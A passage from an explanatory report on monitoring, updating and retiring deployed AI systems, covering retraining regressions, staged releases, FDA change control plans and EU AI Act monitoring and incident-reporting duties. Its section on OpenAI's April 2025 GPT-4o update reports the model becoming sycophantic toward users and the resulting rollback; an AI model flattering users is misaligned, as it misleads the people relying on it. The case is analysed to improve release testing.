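| Narrower use | The fault affects a group the operator can identify | Nobody knows which cases are affected |
| Rollback | The fault began with an update | The outside world changed, not the system |
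| Retraining | The right answers have changed and recent labels are sound | The records are corrupt, or the model altered the outcomes |
| Full suspension | Grave harm is possible and its limits are unknown | The system still does more good than the fallback |

Human review is feasible for the clinic's 33 images a day, but reviewing the main hospital's 300 or so would take about 15 hours a day at three minutes each. Rolling back to an older version of the model would not have helped the clinic, since that version would presumably have performed poorly on the dark images too.

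Fully suspending a faulty system can do harm. The ward alert in the earlier example prevented 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. If a fault halved that number, the alert would still prevent 20, and switching it off would lose that remaining benefit. Suspension would be right if staff had stopped checking patients who had not triggered an alert, because a missed alert would then falsely reassure them.

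### How retraining brings back old faults

Retraining can change a model's answers to many cases, including ones it used to get right. If accuracy on 1,000 test images rises from 90 to 91 per cent, the new version may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 new ones.

Some of the new errors may be ones that somebody had already fixed. Suppose a bank's loan model keeps misjudging freelancers, so the bank adds 2,000 freelancers' records to the training data. Two years later, a new team retrains the model on the latest 12 months of data, which include few freelancers, and the model misjudges them again. Software faults can return in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround and exposed an old compiler fault.

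The way to stop past faults from returning is to keep a permanent test for each one and reject any version that fails a test. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair that calls for retesting. They would also retest systems that modify themselves, treating each change the system keeps as a new version and having a person confirm the important changes.

Afdideh and colleagues tried out preset rules for such decisions on a model that predicts sepsis. They retrained it ten times and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. Their rules rejected any version with a sensitivity below 65 per cent and sent a version to clinicians for review if its sensitivity was more than 1.5 percentage points below the original 72.3 per cent.

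When the researchers mixed another hospital's data into the training set, sensitivity was 70.2 per cent and the rules required a review. When they added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records, sensitivity fell to 42.8 per cent and the rules required the model to be rejected. The AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a team that monitored only the AUC might have released the model.

These were engineered tests with illustrative thresholds, so they show little about how the rules would work in a hospital. The rules also approved a version with a sensitivity of 69.7 per cent, which seems inconsistent with a tolerance of 1.5 points. A team that automates such decisions should test the rules as carefully as the model.

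### Keeping a fallback in working order

In the test with corrupted records, the live model also failed on the new data, so neither version was fit to use. The labels were corrupt too, so a real team would first have to check whether the failure came from the model or the data. An operator in this position needs a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as radiologists with time to read the images.

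Fallbacks become less reliable when nobody uses them. Staff leave or get out of practice, and an old version of the software may no longer read the current data format or may lack a recent security fix. The operator should keep the earlier model with its prompts, filters and settings, and regularly rehearse switching to it. Rehearsals show how long the switch takes, which the operator needs to know to estimate the consequences of delay.

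### Trying out a new version

Before release, the provider can run the new version silently beside the old one, on the same live X-rays. If the answers are a simple yes or no, radiologists have to label only the images on which the versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 of 2,000 images and the new one is right on 65 of these. It has then corrected 65 errors and introduced 35, which raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Radiologists will not find errors that both versions make, because they do not check the images on which the versions agree.

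Silent running is harder with agents. Two versions of the travel company's assistant cannot both refund the same ticket, so the new version, running silently, can only propose an action. The conversation then continues from what the live version did, and the company never learns how the new version would have handled the rest.

A limited release tests the new version where its outputs have real consequences, but only for a few users. The operator might give it to a random 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone, and set the conditions for each increase in advance. The other users keep the old version, so an unusual week affects both groups and does not distort the comparison.

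The size of the trial group determines which faults are likely to appear. The company needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. With 20,000 conversations a month, a 1 per cent release would take 15 months to reach that number, and a 10 per cent release about six weeks. Small operators therefore have to accept larger trial groups or miss rarer faults.

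### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

A limited release also fails if the operator measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

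The update had done well in tests and in the user trial, but some expert testers had doubts, mostly about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than these doubts and released the update.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings to train the update, so the update was likely to score well on them.

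| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version again, and paying users are due to follow that day |
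| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

The Decoder (2025) reported the order in which users got the earlier version back, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. As a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm before the rollback was ready. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The response was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people.

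Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI thus lacked a test for a requirement it had already written down.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give expert testers' views more weight, sometimes add a trial with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected its effect to be small.

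Giving testers more weight has a drawback, because they will sometimes feel uneasy about a good update. It would make sense for their doubts to trigger a specific test instead of an automatic veto. In this case, a few hundred conversations in which the user was plainly wrong might have exposed the problem.

### Approving updates in advance

OpenAI could change its model whenever it wished, but a manufacturer of medical devices in the US generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from careless updates but also slows corrections. A December 2022 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a defined range of later changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once the plan is approved, can make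 them without a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It explains how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every site will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and deliver the update to users. It includes the pass marks for each test.
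3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

For the X-ray model, a plan might cover retraining to raise sensitivity and adding support for two new makes of scanner. It could not cover a new purpose, because the device has to stay within its intended use. The FDA also considers it too difficult to judge in advance most changes to the conditions or patients a device is meant for.

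If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against gradual decline. If each update could be one percentage point less accurate than the last, six updates could lower accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent while each passed a comparison with the version before it.

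The FDA's current guidance, dated August 2025, keeps the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. In subgroups of patients, it could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin.

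Most devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance* puts the total number of devices with a plan at around 107. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

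Other countries may adopt similar procedures. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the document gives regulators principles for writing their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. The EU AI Act also allows for changes that a provider has specified in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues find no EU equivalent of the American procedure.

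Such plans suit models with a narrow task and a clear pass mark. They will probably be harder to write for generative AI because nobody can list all its possible outputs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

### Retiring a system

Some systems are not worth correcting. The operator should decide at launch what would make it retire the system, because people grow attached to projects they have spent money on. Reasons include a serious fault that nobody can correct, a change in the law, the end of the supplier's support, a replacement that does better in a direct comparison, and persistent losses. The travel company, for example, might retire its assistant if costs exceed benefits for three months in a row, so that one bad month during an airline strike would not be enough.

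Before switching off a system, the operator has to find out who depends on it. A bank's loan score may also feed a fraud filter, a debt collection list and a monthly report to managers. Service logs show which programs request the score, but not which employees copy it into spreadsheets. To find those employees, the bank can announce trial shutdowns, first for an hour and then for a day, with engineers ready to restore the service.

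An operator must keep some records after it retires a system. A customer the bank refuses in 2027 may complain in 2029, and the bank will then need the model version, the inputs and the reasons for the decision. It should also keep the test results and the history of faults to help whoever builds the replacement. It should delete personal data that no longer serve a purpose. An operator that uses a hosted model usually cannot keep a copy of it, but can at least save the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions before the supplier withdraws it.

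The replacement needs its own baseline, alarm thresholds and tests for the old system's faults. Running both systems together for a while lets the operator compare them and switch back if necessary. Once the old system is off, someone must cancel its passwords and permissions, since a forgotten agent that can still issue refunds is a security risk. The operator should also keep measuring outcomes for some months. If a hospital retires an alert without replacing it and more patients on the ward then deteriorate, the alert may have been more useful than its scores indicated.

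## Legal duties of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, software that sorts CVs. The bank's loan model in the earlier examples would be high-risk, and the hospital's X-ray model almost certainly would be too. The travel company's assistant would not be high-risk, so although the company must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, the Act does not require anyone to monitor the answers. When the Commission prepared the law, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would remain unregulated, according to the AI Act Service Desk, its help site for companies.

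An amending law of July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. This section first explains how the duties will work once they apply.

### How the Act divides the work

*Article 72* sets out the provider's central duty, which is to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data for as long as the product is in use, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the product still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the product interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation.

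If the provider has reason to think the product breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product immediately, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. Providers and deployers both need records of a system's events. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log these events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control.

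| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a monitoring plan and instructions for use | Follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee the system |
| Data | Collect and analyse performance data from all users | Check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
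| Suspected risk | Investigate the cause and correct the product | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use |
| People affected | Tell deployers about corrections | Tell workers and, for many systems, anyone the decisions concern |

### One hiring system from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants. The provider launches it in January 2028, so the Act applies in full. The chain receives 1,000 applications a month, half of them from women, and recruiters interview only applicants the program recommends.

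Before it starts using the program, the chain tells its staff and their representatives about it, because the program will also rank employees who apply for promotion. It also tells outside applicants. It puts an experienced recruiter in charge of oversight, gives her training and time, and authorises her to overrule or stop the ranking. According to the instructions, the provider tested the program only on CVs in German and English, so recruiters read CVs in Polish themselves.

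The instructions also require users to compare recommendation rates for men and women every month. In May the program recommends 30 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women. In June, after an update, it recommends 30 per cent of men (150 of 500) and 18 per cent of women (90 of 500). The gap of 12 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still have a cause other than a fault in the program, such as a batch of warehouse jobs for which fewer women had the required licence. The recruiter rereads 100 of the rejected women's CVs and finds that the program now treats any break in employment as missing experience, which has moved women who took parental leave down the list.

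Under Article 26, the chain must act once it has reason to consider that the program, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even without proof of discrimination. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) without undue delay, and stop using the program. If the case also counts as a serious incident, separate reporting rules apply.

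The duty to suspend leaves less room for trade-offs than the calculation for the X-ray model did. But EU product law defines a risk of this kind as one that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an ordinary error does not trigger the duty. The supermarket can manage a suspension, because reading all the applications takes 50 hours a month at three minutes per CV.

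The provider now checks its 40 other customers and finds the same fall at 14. It disables the update for everyone, looks for the cause with the supermarket chain, and tests a correction. The June update rejected about 55 women whom the May version would probably have recommended, so the chain has recruiters reconsider them. The Act does not explicitly require this reconsideration, but without it the chain could face claims under discrimination law.

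Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If applicants have a year to sue, the deployer should keep its logs for at least that long, within the limits of data protection law.

The chain can compare men with women relatively easily because it can ask applicants their sex. Data on ethnicity, health or religion have stronger legal protection. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The chain must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not share them with anyone else. It may therefore find that the program disadvantages an ethnic minority but be unable to send the provider the records that show this. The provider would have to work from summary figures or repeat the test on its own data.

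### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire all of a provider's duties, sometimes without noticing. *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens.

- **Rebranding.** The supermarket puts its own name on the ranking program. A contract can still assign the duties to someone else.
- **Substantial modification.** The supermarket changes the program in a way that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance, for instance by retraining it on the CVs of past employees.
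- **A new purpose.** The supermarket takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general office assistant, and turns it into one that ranks applicants.

The last of these is probably the easiest to do by accident, since a manager can do it just by writing a prompt. The supermarket would then need a monitoring plan, technical documentation and a formal assessment of a product whose inner workings it has never seen. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, as many suppliers have good reason to do.

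Article 25 also requires companies that supply parts or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give its provider. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that fine-tune a model (train it further) or build it into a product from the model's own provider and from deployers. In the earlier example of the shop's chatbot, the records that explain the June change may be spread across several of these companies.

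### Banks and police

Banks already monitor their models under financial law, so the Act does not require them to do it twice. A bank that uses a high-risk system fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the financial rules on internal governance, and it keeps the system's logs with the records those rules require. A bank that provides such a system may build the monitoring plan into its existing procedures if this gives equivalent protection.

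The concession for providers is limited to systems such as credit scoring, but the one for deployers is not, so as worded a bank could also rely on it for hiring software. That seems generous, because following rules written to keep banks solvent does not necessarily reveal whether a program rejects mothers. But the concession mentions only the duty to monitor, so on the most natural reading, a bank that suspects a risk must still suspend the system and inform the authority.

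Police forces do not have to give providers sensitive operational data. The provider of a face-matching system may therefore never learn about the failures that matter most, such as a wrong match that led to an arrest. Article 26 partly compensates for this by adding controls for police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They need permission from a court or an independent authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, except when making an initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If refused permission, they must stop and delete the data. They must record every use in the case file and report annually to regulators, and they may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on a match.

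Other public bodies may not use a high-risk system that should be listed in the EU's public database but is not.

### Fines

For most of these duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, which cites Article 99. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so one with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million. The 2026 amendments extend this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. They also add fines for companies that fail to cooperate as Article 25 requires.

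The list of duties to which the €15 million ceiling applies does not include Article 72 itself. This omission has limited effect because the list does include the duty to have a quality management system, and Article 17 requires that system to cover post-market monitoring. National law must also provide penalties for any other infringement.

Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can fine the providers of these systems for breaking any applicable provision. If OpenAI sold a CV-ranking program built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while the national authority would supervise a supermarket using the program. National authorities still supervise systems that banks and the police provide.

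### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Its preamble gives two reasons for delaying those duties. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so was the appointment of the national authorities that would check it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, member states were due to appoint these authorities by August 2025, but several still had not done so in summer 2026.

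| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Hiring, credit scoring, exams, policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | A benefits office's risk score | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendments also changed the rules for the monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, which makes sense because monitoring a model that reads X-rays has little in common with monitoring one that ranks CVs. But regulators will find it harder to compare plans, and providers of hiring software will have only three months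 between the guidance and their first legal deadline.

A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a product before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules for that product until it significantly changes the design. A CV ranker launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that apply to an identical rival launched a month later. The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay redesigning an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer. Its effect depends on what counts as a significant change. The Commission is preparing guidelines on the related idea of substantial modification, according to IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents.

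### Do the providers' monitoring duties already apply?

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That chapter contains the deployers' duties in Article 26, as well as Articles 12, 19, 20 and 25, so these are clearly postponed. But Article 72 and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, are in Chapter IX, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move.

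Two public sources differ on when these duties apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting and the related duties of providers and deployers.

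The first reading is formally right, since the amended provision on dates postpones only parts of Chapter III. But the second is more convincing in practice, mainly because of the exemption for older systems. As amended, Article 111 says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect "only if" their designs change significantly from that date on. Every CV ranker in use today reached the market before December 2027, so even if Article 72 is in force, it does not yet apply to any of them.

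Other parts of the Act support this conclusion. The rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor against. In explaining the new regime for machinery, the preamble groups Articles 72 and 73 with rules that should apply by August 2028. The Commission's September 2027 deadline for its guidance on monitoring plans also fits a start in December of that year.

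Someone could argue that the exemption has already ended, because a few parts of Chapter III, such as the rules on bodies that certify products, already apply. The preamble makes that argument weak, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it. For now, a provider of hiring software with no monitoring plan is unlikely to be penalised, but one that plans to launch a product in 2028 should already be collecting the data for its baseline.

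### General-purpose models

The delay does not affect providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, run adversarial tests, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For agents, the AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk.

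The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these short legal duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

In the safety chapter, signatories promise to monitor a model after release to find out whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. The code suggests several methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. It also lists privacy-preserving analysis of logs, which Anthropic built Clio to do. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including those with the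 fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Without such access, outsiders can usually test only the finished product.

The code also requires providers to assign responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a provider must assign: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and giving assurance that the work is sound. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Whoever leads the monitoring role may not also run research or product development, since that person would be checking risks that their own department created.

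These commitments concern large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They do little to help the supermarket, because a language model can comply with the whole code and still rank mothers below other applicants.

### Rules outside the EU

Other jurisdictions have chosen different people to bind and different ways of making them monitor.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires after launch | Status |
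|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 (United States) | Federal agencies | Continuing monitoring of high-impact AI, with human oversight and a route of appeal | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
| House Bill 3773 (Illinois) | Employers | No monitoring as such, but employers are liable for discriminatory effects | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SS1/23 (United Kingdom) | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Performance monitoring and independent validation | In effect since 17 May 2024 |
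| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Mainly businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Risk management, human oversight and records for high-impact AI | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The American federal rule is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees government agencies for the president. It covers AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must check for declining performance, harmful effects, and changes in the system or its surroundings. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum does not bind private companies.

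Illinois law is the closest match to the supermarket's case. An employer there breaks the law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, even an unintended one, and it must tell people that it uses AI for such decisions. The statute doesn't require a plan, a log or an overseer. Employers have a reason to monitor but can choose how, which suits a company with good statisticians but is little help to one that doesn't know where to start. The law also works only if somebody complains, and rejected applicants seldom know how a program ranked them. Rules like California's can fill part of this gap. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, eight times the EU's minimum.

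The British rules for banks are the most technically demanding. They come from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, and build on an approach that American regulators set out in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, ranks them by importance, sets limits for their performance, and has people who did not build a model check it. Supervisors can question the bank about this in regular meetings. The approach requires specialist staff and a regulator who visits, and most employers have neither. It is also meant mainly to keep the bank safe, so a model that reliably turns away good customers from one district could pass.

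Like the EU's law, South Korea's singles out sensitive uses, including hiring and lending, but its penalties are far lighter. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Monitoring would cost a large company many times more than the fine, so compliance will depend mostly on reputation and orders from the ministry.

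### Lack of access, lack of skill

Critics of the EU's approach argue that deployers cannot do what Article 26 expects of them. The supermarket, for example, did not build the ranking program, cannot inspect the model and employs no statisticians.

The Act partly addresses this by matching a deployer's duty to what the deployer can see. The supermarket has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep only the logs under its control. It found the problem in June from two percentages and a recruiter's reading of some CVs, and did not need the model's code. The provider could not have read the CVs with the same knowledge of the jobs.

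This answer depends on good instructions, and the company that writes them has an interest in not learning about problems. If the instructions had only advised users to "review results regularly", the supermarket might never have compared men with women. Regulators should therefore examine the instructions closely, and a sensible buyer will ask before signing which measurements to take, how often, and what result should cause alarm.

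Small deployers have too few cases to detect many changes in a system's results quickly, and no instructions can solve that. Detecting a fall in women's recommendation rate from 30 to 18 per cent, with the error rates used for the X-ray test, requires data on about 155 men and 155 women. An employer with 60 applicants a year would need more than five years to collect it. Only the provider can pool the figures of many such employers, which is the best argument for placing the main duty on providers in Article 72. But that article provides only that deployers "may" supply data, and Article 26 obliges them to inform the provider "where relevant". A provider that wants regular figures from its customers should require them in the contract.

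### Will the duties become paperwork?

The other common objection is that companies will produce documents instead of monitoring their systems. A company can write a plan, keep a log and name an overseer without anyone looking at the results.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on Sharma's work as a consultant assessing about a dozen organisations that use AI. Sharma found that teams would spend weeks debating whether they were providers or deployers and then stop. When asked to name every AI system in use, people listed three or four, until someone from human resources remembered a screening tool on trial. Many companies had an organisation chart but could not name a person with the authority to intervene. They had record-keeping policies but could not prove that these covered the AI systems. When Sharma asked at what point they would suspend a system, often nobody answered.

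Sharma's observations come from only a dozen clients, and Sharma sells help with the problems described. Still, the observations support both sides of the argument. Sharma mostly recommends keeping documents, such as a list of systems and a record of who oversees each. But a company can't monitor a screening tool it doesn't know it has, so for such a company the paperwork is the first useful step.

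A regulator can also compare the documents with practice. An inspector who visits the supermarket could ask for the last alert, the name of the person who handled it and the log entries from that day. A company that monitors its system can provide these within an hour, while one that only wrote a plan will have no alert to show, or an alert with no response. Dropping the binding template may help by making providers think about their own product when they write a plan, though they could just as easily copy the voluntary template.

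It is less certain that anybody will ask such questions. An authority needs inspectors who understand both the statistics and the industry, and countries that appointed their authority late have until December 2027 to find these inspectors.

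## Reporting serious incidents

The operator and the provider handle most faults that monitoring reveals themselves. If a fault has done serious harm, the law may also require one of them to report it to a public authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty primarily as an early warning system that lets regulators see a dangerous pattern while it is still small.

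### Which events count

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report an event if a high-risk system has led to one of four kinds of harm:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report a serious incident if its system is reasonably likely to have caused it, even indirectly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, gives the example of a faulty image analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The provider must report this even though the doctor made the final decision.

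Deciding when harm is serious is harder. Freshfields reports that the draft counts any stay in hospital as serious harm to health, but counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it is grave and affects many people. A provider could therefore have to report one patient's extra night in hospital, but would not have to report a program that rejects one woman because of her sex. Damage to property counts as serious only if it exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised the Act's own terms as vague, so providers need such thresholds, even rough ones.

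The European Commission appears not to have published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents. The AI Act required it to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November. Its web page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still described the text as a draft in late May 2026. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The final guidance is less urgent now that the high-risk rules have been postponed, since on the more convincing reading nobody will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

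### Deadlines and the chain of reports

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident immediately after they establish a likely causal link between it and their AI system. It also sets final deadlines, counted from the day someone becomes aware of the incident.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Any listed harm, unless a shorter limit applies | 15 days |
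| A death | 10 days |
| Critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly disrupted | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries in the same way | 2 days |

A provider that does not yet know the cause can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

Reporting usually starts with the deployer, which sees the harm first. It must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The provider reports to the authority of each country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission at once. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers will report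 to the AI Office instead of national authorities for systems that the office supervises, such as a CV ranker that OpenAI built on its own model.

Medical devices mostly follow their own reporting rules. The hospital whose X-ray model missed five abnormalities after a scanner update would report under those rules. Article 73 would apply only if the fault also infringed fundamental rights, for example by affecting one ethnic group much more than others.

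Reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. The Act's monitoring duties are meant to prevent this, but an inspector can prove a late report far more easily than a poor choice of measurements.

### One incident, day by day

The supermarket chain's hiring program shows how the deadlines interact. After an update in June 2028, it began rejecting women who had taken parental leave.

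| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 July | The June figures show the gap between men and women | None yet, as the cause may be innocent |
| Tuesday 4 July | The recruiter rereads 100 CVs and finds the fault. The chain stops using the program and informs the provider and the authority | The 15 days begin and will end on 19 July |
| Wednesday 5 July | The provider finds the same fault at 14 other customers, in four countries | Probably a widespread infringement, so the report is now due on 7 July |
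| Thursday 6 July | The provider sends an incomplete report to all four authorities, then disables the update | The provider has met the deadline |
| Thursday 13 July | | Last day for the authorities to take measures |
| August | The provider sends the full report, with the cause, a risk assessment and the correction | Article 73 sets no fixed date for this |

On 4 July the chain knew of about 55 women whom the update had probably excluded. If the other 14 customers are each about as large as the chain, the total is over 800, so the breach is almost certainly serious.

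A provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hamper a later investigation. The draft guidance gives replacing the faulty component and changing log files as examples. But the update also has to be disabled quickly, because it rejects more women every day it stays live. On 6 July, the provider can meet both demands by saving a copy of the faulty version and its logs, sending a short report, and then disabling the update, all within the hour.

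Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves some doubt about when the 15-day reporting period begins. It counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that a deployer's discovery starts the provider's 15 days, or only that a deployer has its own 15 days when it takes over the provider's duties. A careful provider will count from whichever discovery comes first, and will require its customers by contract to tell it about an incident the day they discover it.

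### Rules for general-purpose and frontier models

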